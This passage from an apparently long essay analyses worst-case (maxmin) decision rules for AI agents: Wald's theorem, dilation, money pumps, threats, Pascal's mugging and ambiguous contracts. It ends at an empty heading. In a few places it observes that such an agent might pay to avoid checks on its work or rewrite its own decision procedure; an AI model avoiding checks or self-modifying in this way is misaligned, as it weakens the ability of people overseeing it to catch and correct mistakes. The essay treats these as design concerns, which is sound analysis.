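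A maxmin agent that can randomise never picks an action if some alternative does better in every state, because that alternative would also have a higher worst-case score. Its choice is therefore optimal for some prior, a probability distribution held before seeing any evidence. Kuzmics (2017) concludes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but always chooses as if maximising it, even when using Wald's worst-case rule.

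You can't identify a worst-case agent from one decision. The maxmin agent asks before running the untested change, but so does an expected-utility maximiser that puts the chance of failure at 0.30. You need to compare decisions and find some that no single prior can explain together. For example, Soares's agent refuses the heads ticket when offered only that ticket, as if the chance of heads were at most 0.45, and refuses the tails ticket when offered only that one, as if the chance of heads were at least 0.55.

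This difference disappears if the agent makes all its choices at once. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) consider a trader who can buy or sell one unit of an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. If the trader thinks the chance of 1 is between 0.25 and 0.75, the asset's expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5, and a maxmin trader who sees a price in that range won't trade. Economists have used this kind of behaviour to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

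Now make the trader fix their orders before seeing the price. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and carries no information about the asset's value V. The trader could plan to stay out between −0.5 and 0.5. Alternatively, they could buy whenever the price is below 0 and sell whenever it is above. The new plan adds a purchase a quarter of the time, at an average price of −0.25, and a sale a quarter of the time, at an average price of 0.25. The extra expected profit is

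¼ · (V + 0.25) + ¼ · (0.25 − V) = 0.125

whether the asset turns out to be worth 1 or −1. A maxmin trader who plans ahead therefore doesn't stay out, and behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove this for a much wider range of markets, including ones where prices carry information.

If a designer uses a worst-case rule once, to choose an AI agent's policy for every situation, Wald's theorem suggests that the policy will usually be optimal for some prior. But if the agent applies the rule afresh at each step, its behaviour may not fit any prior.

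Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) treats the theorem as a more purely consequentialist foundation for expected utility than the usual axioms, since it starts from avoiding needlessly bad results. But the foundation is weaker than it looks, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable prior exists, and that prior might give a remote disaster a probability that nobody would defend.

### An adversary who pays for changing the odds

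Maxmin expected utility treats every distribution in C as equally worth guarding against. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed an alternative, multiplier preferences, which macroeconomists use for decisions based on models they don't fully trust. The agent has a best-estimate distribution P and imagines an adversary who can replace it with any distribution Q, at a price that rises with the distance between them. If w is the agent's money, the agent scores an option by

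min over Q of { E_Q[w] + t · KL(Q, P) }

where E_Q is the average under Q and t > 0 sets the price. KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of Q(s) · log(Q(s)/P(s)) over all the states. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise.

The minimum has an exact solution. Let Z = E_P[exp(−w/t)], and define a distribution Q* by

Q*(s) = P(s) · exp(−w(s)/t) / Z

which moves probability towards the states where the agent has least. Taking logarithms gives log P(s) = log Q*(s) + w(s)/t + log Z, and substituting this into the divergence gives, for every Q,

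E_Q[w] + t · KL(Q, P) = −t log Z + t · KL(Q, Q*)

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is smallest, at zero, when Q = Q*. The score is therefore −t log E_P[exp(−w/t)].

The same expression appears in ordinary risk aversion. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) has utility 1 − exp(−aw) and trusts P completely. Its certainty equivalent c, the sure amount it likes as much as a gamble, satisfies exp(−ac) = E_P[exp(−aw)], so c = −(1/a) log E_P[exp(−aw)]. With a = 1/t, the two formulas are identical.

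For a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, with t = 100, Z = ½ · (e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.684, and the score is −100 · log 0.684, or about $38. The adversary cuts the chance of heads from 0.50 to about 0.27, which lowers the average payoff to about $27, and the penalty for changing the odds adds back about $11. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 would also value the coin flip at about $38, without considering an adversary.

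| t | Value of the coin flip | Chance of heads after the adversary's change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $48.75 | 0.475 |
| 100 | $37.99 | 0.269 |
| 10 | $6.93 | 0.00005 |

The untested change works the same way. With a best estimate of 0.15 for the chance of failure and t = 400, the adversary raises that chance to about 0.27. Running the change then scores about 38, so the agent asks instead, which is worth 40.

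This rule becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, unlike maxmin with a fixed set. With t = 100, a coin flip for $10 is worth $4.88, nearly its average of $5, while a coin flip for $1,000 is worth only about $69. Hill's nested sets were meant to produce this kind of pattern. A CARA agent has it too, which is part of CARA's appeal in a proposal to make AI agents risk-averse about resources.

The multiplier agent and the CARA agent no longer match when some odds are beyond doubt. If the adversary can't change the odds of a coin that everyone has tested, the multiplier agent values a bet on that coin at $50 and a bet on a doubtful one at $38. The CARA agent values both at $38. So the CARA agent can act as if it were cautious about a wrong model, but it is just as cautious where the model is right. Neither agent guards against a danger that has zero probability under P, because the divergence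 is infinite for any Q that gives it positive probability.

### Should an ideal agent be ambiguity-averse?

A friend of Soares claimed to use maxmin expected utility and said that no expected-utility maximiser could share his preferences. Soares described two who could. "Paranoid Perry" believes that nature always sees which ticket he buys and then sets the coin's bias against him. "Cautious Caul" believes that every possible bias is real in some part of the world, and cares only about the part with the worst odds. Both refuse each ticket on its own but accept the two together. Soares concluded that ambiguity-averse agents are possible, but that ambiguity aversion in people is a bias, since hardly anyone would endorse Perry's beliefs or Caul's values.

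He also argued that the rule doesn't make an agent cautious. In his Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and choose a drawer. One drawer pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, the other drawer has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning a prize large enough (more than $99,200) to give it the higher expected value. A maxmin agent that values money linearly takes this second drawer, because it considers only the expected value in the worse box and ignores the risk within that box.

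Soares would put caution into the utility function. If losing $1,000 would hurt more than its dollar value suggests, the function should reflect that, and an agent maximizing expected utility will then avoid the gamble. He is right that maxmin expected utility is no substitute for risk aversion. But a maxmin agent can use the same utility function, so the example doesn't count against combining maxmin with risk aversion.

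Another of his examples involves a tennis match that is already over. A maxmin agent that knows its probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but not which, refuses to back either player, even at a billion to one. This looks absurd, but the agent can avoid it by using Raiffa's coin flip to choose a player, which gives it a half chance of winning the bet whoever won the match. The objection works only against an agent that can't randomise or won't stick to the result.

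Some readers replied that ambiguity aversion makes sense because people who offer bets often know something you don't. Soares agreed, but pointed out that an expected-utility maximiser can be suspicious too. A commenter on his last essay gave the example of someone who flips a coin, looks at it and then offers you a bet. You can think heads has a 50% chance and still refuse, because the offer is evidence about how the coin landed.

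Soares acknowledged that the rule can be a useful heuristic for people, who are overconfident and rarely know their own utilities. He thought expected utility would be the only sane rule for someone who had no biases and could compute every action's utility correctly. Real AI agents don't meet that description either, so his argument leaves open whether a worst-case rule would help an agent that is often overconfident.

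His objection to the hypothesis set is harder to answer. The rule treats some uncertainty as ambiguity and the rest as ordinary risk, and he saw no principled way to decide which is which. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises a related problem for maximality, which permits any action that no alternative beats under every distribution in the set. A tiny, arbitrary change to the set's boundary can change the result from no preference at all to a definite preference.

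Maxmin scores change smoothly. Raising the upper end of the failure range by 0.01 lowers the score for running the untested change by 3 points. But the agent's choice can still change as the upper end rises from 0.30 to 0.40, so someone has to justify the number. An expected-utility maximiser's estimate of 0.15 needs justification too. The maxmin agent's designer can defend a range on weaker evidence than a single number would need, but only the end of the range that looks worst for an action affects its score, and that end often has the least data behind it.

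## Learning new facts and keeping to plans

An agent that works for hours or days keeps learning things between its decisions. An expected-utility maximiser that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule still prefers to carry out its plan as facts come in. A maxmin agent, however, can prefer to abandon its plan as soon as it learns something, even if it foresaw exactly what it might learn.

### Switching bets after the draw

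Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and a winning bet pays $100. Before the draw, a maxmin agent values a bet on "black or yellow" at $66.67 and a bet on "red or yellow" at $33.33, so it chooses "black or yellow".

Someone then draws a ball, looks at it and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. The usual way to update a hypothesis set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. If b is the original chance of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, then

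P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

The chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1, so the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. In their worst cases, red is now worth $33.33 and black is worth nothing. The agent would pay up to $33.33 to switch to the bet it had ranked lower.

The yellow balls hedged the bet against there being few black ones. Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, it is left with an unhedged bet on black.

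Someone who knows this can build a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. For example, if the agent starts with a bet on "red or yellow", it will pay $10 to swap it for a bet on "black or yellow". If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another $10 to swap back.

| Ball drawn | Agent that never swaps | Agent that accepts each swap |
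|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $80 |
| Black | $0 | −$20 |
| Yellow | $100 | $90 |

This pump doesn't work on an expected-utility maximiser. If it prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", it must think black is more likely than red, and it will still think so after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

*Two out of three ain't bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) explains the general conflict using two properties. An agent is consequentialist if it judges a later choice only by what can still happen, ignoring what it could have won in situations that didn't arise. It is dynamically consistent if it still prefers the plan it judged best at the start. An agent has both properties exactly when it obeys the sure-thing principle and updates by Bayes' rule. Anyone who makes the common choices with Ellsberg's urn must therefore give up at least part of one property.

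### When evidence widens the range

In some cases, a range of probabilities becomes wider, not narrower as you would expect, whatever the new evidence turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied these cases in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993) and call the effect dilation.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a simple example. Ten black marbles and ten white ones fill two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles in each, but the agent doesn't know how the colours are split. A fair coin selects an urn and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If X holds k black marbles, the chance of black is

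½ · k/10 + ½ · (10 − k)/10 = ½

for every k, so the bet has an expected value of exactly 1.

Now suppose the agent is told which urn the coin selected. Either urn could hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the bet's expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 3. A maxmin agent will therefore refuse the bet and end up with 0. If it foresees this, it will pay any amount less than 1 to avoid being told.

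An expected-utility maximiser never does this, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Write E for each thing the agent might learn. Choosing after learning has an expected value of

Σ P(E) · max over a of EU(a | E)

which is at least as high as the value of the best single action chosen without learning, because an average of maximums can't be lower than the maximum of the averages. For example, an agent that knows X holds eight black marbles and Y holds two would value the bet at 2.2 if the urn is X and at −0.2 if it is Y. It would bet only on X, so learning which urn it is raises the value of its position from 1 to 1.1.

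Good's proof uses the same distribution throughout, but the maxmin agent uses a different one for each urn. If the urn is X, the agent's worst case is that X has no black marbles. If the urn is Y, the worst case is that Y has none. These can't both be true, since the two urns hold ten black marbles between them.

If the urns were data centres and the marbles were servers on which a patch works or fails, the agent would have a reason not to check which data centre it is working in. That is a bad trait in an agent whose mistakes people want to catch early. Dilation requires distributions in which the news and the event are related, so the designer can prevent some cases by excluding from the hypothesis set relationships they know don't exist. That wouldn't work here, because the urn does affect the chance of black.

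Bradley and Steele consider it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, and they count this example against maxmin expected utility. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every distribution. This rule sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid evidence but never requires it to, and they note that no rule for sets of probabilities does better. An engineer might want more than that, since an agent permitted either to run a check or to pay to skip it still needs a way to choose.

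### Should these results change anyone's mind about the urn?

In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that if you treat Ellsberg's choices as rational, you have to accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting money that is already spent affect a decision. In one of their examples, an agent can choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" immediately, or wait until it hears whether the ball is yellow. The agent chooses without the information because, with a $100 prize, choosing immediately is worth $66.67 to it and waiting is worth $33.33. Waiting is worth less because the agent knows that it would bet on red if it heard that the ball wasn't yellow.

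Siniscalchi replied that this agent does not dislike information itself. If the agent waits to learn more, it will also make the decision using its later preferences, which conflict with its present ones. If it could commit in advance to a response to each piece of news, the news could never hurt, because the agent could plan to ignore it.

He also pointed out that the news in this example is useless even to an agent that can commit, and changed the example to make it useful. Suppose that without the news, the agent can bet either on "red or yellow" or on black alone. With the news, it can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow, and otherwise choose between red and black. The best bet without the news is worth $33.33. An agent that could commit would plan to bet on yellow or black, depending on the news, and that plan is worth $66.67. An agent that can't commit knows it will bet on red rather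 than black, so its position is still worth $33.33 and it gains nothing from the news.

Siniscalchi's explanation is right, but the agent still goes without the information. He also takes the agent's preferences as given. He argues that if someone has thought carefully about their conflicting preferences and still has them, a theorist who objects is only expressing a different taste. This is a reasonable defence of a person but a much weaker one of an AI agent, because the designers don't have to give it those preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had argued that people construct a decision model to help them think and can replace it if they dislike the results, which describes an engineer's position very well.

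### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that a maxmin agent has trouble with sequences of choices even if it learns nothing between them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow":

- **Bet A** loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

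Suppose an agent that cares only about money is offered two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false, and bet B has the opposite payoffs. Taking both earns $5 for certain, so Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent must take at least one. But if the agent's probability for H is a range from 10% to 80%, the lowest expected value is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. A maxmin agent, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, therefore refuses both if it considers each bet by itself. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents always have sharp probabilities, meaning a single number for each proposition.

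In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) replied that an agent without sharp probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich (2014) defended maxmin expected utility in particular, in *Unsharp sharpness*.

A maxmin agent can pass Elga's test by looking ahead. If it already holds A, adding B guarantees it $5, while refusing B leaves it with a worst case of −$5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too and end up with nothing. Taking A therefore leads to $5 and refusing A leads to $0, so the agent takes A and then B.

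Elga argues against rules that tie later choices to earlier ones. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is offered B after refusing A, and in another she is only ever offered B. The money at stake is the same, so a rule shouldn't require her to accept B in one situation and let her refuse it in the other. The maxmin agent that looks ahead doesn't violate this, because it would refuse B in both situations. It accepts B only if it already holds A, and then its total winnings are different.

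Elga's argument still works against an agent that doesn't know B is coming. That agent refuses A, then refuses B, and misses a guaranteed $5. An expected-utility maximiser always accepts at least one of the bets, even without knowing B is coming, because it accepts A if its probability for H is below 60% and B if its probability is above 40%. AI agents rarely have a full list of the choices they will face, so this is a real advantage of sharp probabilities.

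Philosophers have tried to design rules for imprecise probabilities that avoid such problems. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) examined rules discussed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, and found that ambiguity aversion over a series of choices is hard to justify under any of them.

### Four repairs and what they cost

The agent can predict what it will do later and choose the best plan that it will actually follow. Siniscalchi favours this approach, which stops the money pump. An agent holding "red or yellow" can see that it would pay $10 to swap now and, if the ball isn't yellow, another $10 to swap later. Making both swaps has a worst-case value of $13.33, compared with $33.33 for keeping the original bet, so the agent refuses the first swap.

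The drawback of looking ahead is that it makes the agent pay to avoid information. In the marble example, an agent that pays for ignorance and then bets does worse, whichever marble is drawn, than if it had listened and bet anyway. *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* attributes such results to the combination of looking ahead and consequentialism. Siniscalchi says that looking ahead, unlike acting without foresight, doesn't lead to choices that are certain to do worse than some alternative. This is true only if you exclude alternatives that the agent could carry out but knows it won't.

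Another repair is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. In the urn example, the agent would keep its bet on "black or yellow" after learning that the ball isn't yellow, even though its updated hypothesis set favours red. Elga asks why an agent that cares only about money should care about breaking a plan. He compares "Don't break plans!" to "Don't break mirrors!", a rule that nobody has reason to follow unless they dislike the result of breaking it. But a designer has good reason to make the agent keep to the plan, because the plan is worth $66.67 at the start and software can store and follow it. The harder problem is that someone has to work out a response to every possible piece of news in advance. If the agent meets something the plan doesn't cover, it has to choose afresh, and the original problem returns.

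The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that the agent should instead update its hypothesis set in a way that keeps the original plan optimal. For the plan of betting on "black or yellow", one version of their method discards the distributions that make red likelier than black. After the news, the chance of black is between 1/2 and 2/3, so the agent sticks with black. (The infra-Bayesian update, part of a theory of learning agents, also keeps track of payoffs in situations that didn't arise.)

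An agent that updates this way can seem to care about sunk costs. In a version of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example with a $100 prize, the agent can pay a fee to make its bet also win on yellow. If the fee is $30, it pays and plans to bet on black, which is worth $36.67 after the fee. If the fee is $40, it doesn't pay and plans to bet on red, which is worth $33.33. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black in the first case and red in the second, although the fee decision is past and the remaining bets are the same in both cases. Siniscalchi found this less troubling than Al-Najjar and Weinstein did, because the fee affects the choice only through the plan the agent adopts.

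He had a different objection, that Hanany and Klibanoff's method can make an agent's uncertainty depend on a prize it can no longer win. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the agent learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow. If yellow would have won the prize and the agent had planned to bet on black, the method leaves a single distribution, with equal chances of red and black. If yellow would have won nothing, the method keeps the whole set of distributions, in which the chance of red ranges from 1/2 to 1. Because the evidence is the same in both cases, people overseeing such an AI agent could not take its stated probabilities as a summary of its evidence.

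In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed changing the hypothesis set before any news arrives. They require the set to be rectangular, which means that for any two distributions in it, the set must also contain the distribution that combines the first's probabilities for the news with the second's probabilities for what follows. The agent can then compute its worst case one step at a time, working backwards from the end, and its later choices will agree with its plan. Planning algorithms for robust reinforcement learning often rely on rectangularity.

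In the urn example, the chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red if the ball isn't yellow can be anything from 1/3 to 1. Combining these freely gives distributions in which red has a chance as low as 1/9 or as high as 1. The agent knows that any distribution that doesn't give red exactly 1/3 is false. With the larger set, "black or yellow" has a worst-case value of $0, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start. It is now consistent, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice, and it is pessimistic about a bet whose odds it knows.

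With the same repair, the agent in the marble example refuses the bet before it hears which urn the coin selected. It stops paying to avoid the news, but only because it considers the bet worthless with or without the news.

### Would exploitation push an AI towards expected utility?

Some writers on AI have argued that advanced systems will end up maximising expected utility because agents that don't can be exploited. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out this argument and rejects it. The argument assumes that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility, and that sufficiently capable systems won't be vulnerable to them.

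Bales replies first that nobody has found such a pump for continuity. In the closest case, an agent will pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a bad outcome, which isn't a certain loss. This reply doesn't help maxmin expected utility, because that rule satisfies continuity but violates independence, and Bales accepts that there are pump arguments for independence.

His doubts about the second assumption are more relevant. A weakness to money pumps does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. That person could often use fraud, better information or threats instead, which also work on expected-utility maximisers. Removing the weakness also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, and computing expected utilities exactly is intractable for a detailed model of the world. Company boards survive fierce competition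 even though they decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Bales concludes that the pressure would push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, but mainly in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious danger. He adds that any behaviour fits some choice of probabilities and utilities, so calling a system an expected-utility maximiser predicts very little by itself.

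The pressure may be somewhat stronger for a maxmin agent than this suggests. Bales notes in a footnote that ordinary events can lead an agent through a bad sequence of choices without anybody trying to exploit it. An AI agent often receives test results and error messages, and any of them could make it abandon a plan or give it a reason to avoid the next check.

An agent that foresees the pump can escape it by refusing the first swap, without changing its preferences. But it would still like to be able to bind itself. If it could pay $10 for "black or yellow" and make sure it never swapped back, its bet would have a worst-case value of $56.67 instead of $33.33. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would therefore have a reason to do so even if nobody was trying to exploit it. By Wald's theorem, its choices would then usually fit some prior. In the urn example, they would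 fit any prior that makes black at least as likely as red.

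## Threats, contracts and other agents

The maxmin agent in the previous section lost money because its preferences changed as it learned. People can also take advantage of an agent whose preferences never change, if they know it plans for the worst case. They could find this out about a widely sold AI agent by testing their own copy.

### When the worst case is an opponent

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player game of this kind, each player has a randomised strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, and that the other player can prevent them from doing any better.

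Suppose a security agent can inspect one of two servers each night, and an intruder attacks one of them. The agent loses nothing if it inspects the server under attack. Otherwise it loses 30 if the attack is on server A and 10 if it is on server B. If the agent inspects A with probability x, its average loss is 30(1 − x) when the intruder attacks A and 10x when the intruder attacks B. A worst-case rule sets x = 3/4 to minimise the larger of these losses, which makes both 7.5. An intruder who knows the rule and the value of x still can't raise the average loss above 7.5, unless they can see each night's draw before attacking. An agent that thinks both attacks are equally likely and maximises expected utility would inspect A every night. An intruder who noticed this would attack B every night, and the agent would lose 10 each time.

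Maximin works well here because the worst case for the agent is the best case for the intruder, which makes the worst case a sensible prediction. This reasoning doesn't hold when the players' interests partly coincide. *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* (Galeazzi and Rich, 2025) uses a Stag Hunt as an example. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare earns 2 whatever the other does, while hunting stag earns 3 if both do it and 0 otherwise. Maximin chooses hare, so two maximin agents earn 2 each when they could have earned 3. Each guards against the other choosing hare, although a hunter who expected the other to hunt stag would earn 1 less by choosing hare.

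### Paying a threat

Suppose someone demands 10 from an agent and threatens to do 100 of damage if it refuses. The agent thinks the chance that they would carry out the threat is between 0 and 0.2, and its best estimate is 0.05. An expected-utility maximiser compares a certain loss of 10 with an expected loss of 5, and refuses. A maxmin agent uses the highest chance, 0.2, so it compares a loss of 10 with an expected loss of 20, and pays. A minimax-regret agent is indifferent, because paying falls 10 short of the best option if the chance is 0, and refusing falls 10 short if the chance is 0.2.

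The maxmin agent pays as long as the upper end of its probability range for the threat being carried out stays above 0.10, so the person making the threat doesn't have to convince the agent that they will probably do it. Choosing randomly between paying and refusing doesn't help the agent. Paying costs 10 whatever the probability that the threat is real, so any chance of refusing makes the worst case worse.

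However, worst-case reasoning can favor refusing, because the threatener might take the money and do the damage anyway. If the agent thinks the chance of this could be as high as 0.15, the worst case is −25 for paying and −20 for refusing, so it refuses. The maxmin agent pays only when paying has a better worst case than refusing across its hypothesis set.

The answer can also change if the agent chooses a policy before any threat arrives. Suppose people threaten only agents they expect to pay. An agent known to pay loses 10, while one known to refuse loses nothing because nobody threatens it. A maxmin agent that compares whole policies therefore refuses.

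Some people might threaten the agent even if they know it refuses to pay. Let s be the highest probability, across the hypothesis set, that a known refuser is still threatened. Refusing then has an expected loss of up to 20s, so the agent prefers to refuse if s is below one half. If the agent can't rule out an opponent who threatens everybody, s is 1 and the agent goes back to paying.

The agent also has to keep to its policy. Once a threat has arrived, refusing can no longer prevent it, and a maxmin agent that recalculates will pay. An expected-utility maximiser that put the chance at 0.15 would have the same problem. A designer could solve it for both agents by forbidding them to pay and making the rule public. Such a rule matters more for AI agents than for individual people, because anyone who sees one copy pay can predict how the other copies are likely to respond.

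### Pascal's mugging

Expected-utility maximisers have a different weakness, which is that others can exploit them with improbable promises of huge rewards. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who knows that Blaise Pascal maximises expected utility. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to reward Pascal for handing over his wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recounts that Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, and he can't find a flaw in the arithmetic.

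Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, raised the problem for AI systems in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He considered an AI that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. A short description can specify an unimaginably large number, so the stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Tiny differences between tiny probabilities would then determine what the AI does.

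A maxmin agent resists extravagant promises better than an expected-utility maximiser does, but it is more vulnerable to extravagant threats. It turns down Bostrom's mugger, who promises a huge reward, if its hypothesis set contains a distribution under which he is certainly lying. In the version in the LessWrong forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people if he is refused. A maxmin agent judges refusal by the highest probability in its set that the threat is genuine, which is at least as high as its best estimate. If paying would remove the danger, the agent therefore pays whenever an expected-utility maximiser with the same best estimate and utilities would, and it may pay when the maximiser would not.

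In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour gives the mugger an argument that relies on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic. If the mugger asked for money to make a catastrophe very slightly less likely, an expected-utility maximiser might pay because so many future lives are at stake. A maxmin agent would refuse if the money did nothing under the distribution that makes the catastrophe most likely.

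Pascal could try to protect himself in advance. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises him to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. A designer could also cap the agent's utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days, a one in 10 quadrillion chance is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. A cap helps a maxmin agent less against threats, because the highest probability in its range may not be tiny. If that probability is one in a thousand and the worst outcome is a loss of a million days, the agent will still give up as many as 1,000 days to avoid it.

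### Contracts that are unclear on purpose

An employer can profit from a maxmin worker without threatening anyone. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) considers an employer who sees the result of a job but not how hard the worker tried. In one example, the job can fail or have either of two successful results, A and B, each worth 2 to the employer.

| Worker's choice | Chance of failure | Chance of A | Chance of B | Cost to worker |
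|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim for A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Aim for B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Full effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The best clear contract pays 1 for either success. Full effort then leaves the worker with 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, the same as aiming for A or B alone. The model assumes the worker breaks ties in the employer's favour. The employer keeps 1. At any lower pay, the worker would aim for only A or B.

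Now suppose the contract pays 3/2 for one of the successes and nothing for the other, but doesn't specify which. A maxmin worker who aims for A assumes that only B pays, and expects to lose 1/4. Full effort earns 3/4 on average under either reading, which just covers its cost, so the worker chooses full effort and the employer keeps 5/4. The worker can't guess which reading the employer will choose, because both cost the employer the same.

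The gain can be much larger than this. If no result costs the employer anything and the worker has n possible actions, an unclear contract can earn the employer up to n − 1 times as much as the best clear one. If some results cost the employer something, this ratio has no limit. The worker sometimes gains too. In another example, an unclear contract makes a more productive action worthwhile, raising the employer's payoff from 3 to 4 and the worker's from 0 to 0.2.

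An unclear contract gives the employer no advantage if the worker can randomise. In the example in the table, the worker can flip a coin between aiming for A and aiming for B, which gives a 1/4 chance of each success. The worker then expects to earn 3/8 under either reading and has 1/8 left after the 1/4 cost of effort, which is better than full effort. So the employer can't get full effort for less than the 1 that a clear contract pays. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that if the worker can randomise, every unclear contract can be replaced by a clear one that gives both sides the same payoffs.

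This is Raiffa's coin again, and it helps only a worker who sticks to the result.

Some kinds of contract are immune even if the worker can't randomise, namely those in which, of any two contracts, one pays at least as much as the other for every result. Simple commissions are an example. If the rate could be 10% or 20% of revenue, a maxmin worker assumes 10% whatever it plans to do, so the employer gains nothing by leaving the rate unclear. Adding a base payment can remove the protection. A base of 5 plus 10% pays more than a plain 30% when revenue is below 25 and less when it is above 25, so which contract is worse for the worker depends on what the worker does.

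Commissions also appeal to cautious employers. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) describes earlier work in which a commission is the best contract for a maxmin employer who doesn't know what actions a worker can take. The paper notes that the employer is the uncertain one in that work, whereas an employer offering an ambiguous contract creates uncertainty to influence the worker.

### Sellers who send coded messages

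Sellers can use the same trick. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017), in *The design of ambiguous mechanisms*, show that a seller can earn more from an ambiguity-averse buyer by hiding some of the rules of the sale or auction (the "mechanism"). Buyers can usually keep part of the value of a purchase by pretending to want the item less than they do, and uncertainty about the rules makes pretending less attractive. In a 2012 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues found that the seller gets a larger share of that value as the number of possible valuations increases, and all of it when the valuations form a continuous range.

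Bose and Renou (2011), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, show that a seller can take all of the buyers' gains even if the buyers start with known probabilities. In a simplified version, two buyers each value an item at 10 or 6, and each knows that the other has a 2/3 chance of valuing it at 10. The seller asks for their valuations, sells to the buyer who names the higher one at that price, and breaks ties with a coin flip. A buyer who values the item at 10 gains nothing by being honest. If the rival is honest, saying 6 wins half the time when the rival also says 6, so it is worth 1/3 · 1/2 · 4, or about 0.67.

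To stop this, the seller first asks both buyers to report their valuations privately and sends each an X or a Y. In one code, X means the rival values the item at 10 and Y means 6. The other code reverses the meanings, and the buyers don't know which code the seller is using. Whichever letter a buyer receives, the chance that the rival values the item at 10 is now either 0 or 1. The seller has deliberately produced dilation, the effect in the marble example. In the worst case the rival says 10 and a lie earns nothing, so a maxmin buyer no longer gains by lying. If the seller charges 9.99 instead of 10, honesty is strictly better.

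Randomising doesn't help this buyer, because mixing in some lies can't improve the worst case. Committing to a plan does help, because the buyer knows before the letter arrives that lying is worth 0.67, and could decide then to lie whichever letter comes. Bose and Renou say that their method achieves more than an ordinary mechanism only if the buyers are dynamically inconsistent in some way. Making the hypothesis set rectangular would remove the inconsistency but not the loss. The buyer would treat the rival's valuation as unknown from the start, and the seller wouldn't need to send the letters.

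### When it pays to be wary

Soares's readers defended ambiguity aversion on the grounds that people who offer bets often know more than the buyer. His 50-cent ticket, which pays $1.10 on heads, earns 5 cents on average if the coin is fair. But a seller who knows that the chance of heads is only 0.4 would be happy to sell it, and the buyer would lose 6 cents on average. If k is the chance that the seller is exploiting such knowledge, the ticket is worth

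5(1 − k) − 6k = 5 − 11k

cents. An expected-utility maximiser should refuse if k is above about 0.45, but it has to estimate k first. The maxmin agent refuses without an estimate, which is useful when it has no idea what the seller knows. The cost is that it also refuses when the seller knows nothing.

This defence works for bets because refusing one is safe, but it doesn't work for threats, where refusing is the dangerous option and caution leads the agent to give in.

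### Who survives competition?

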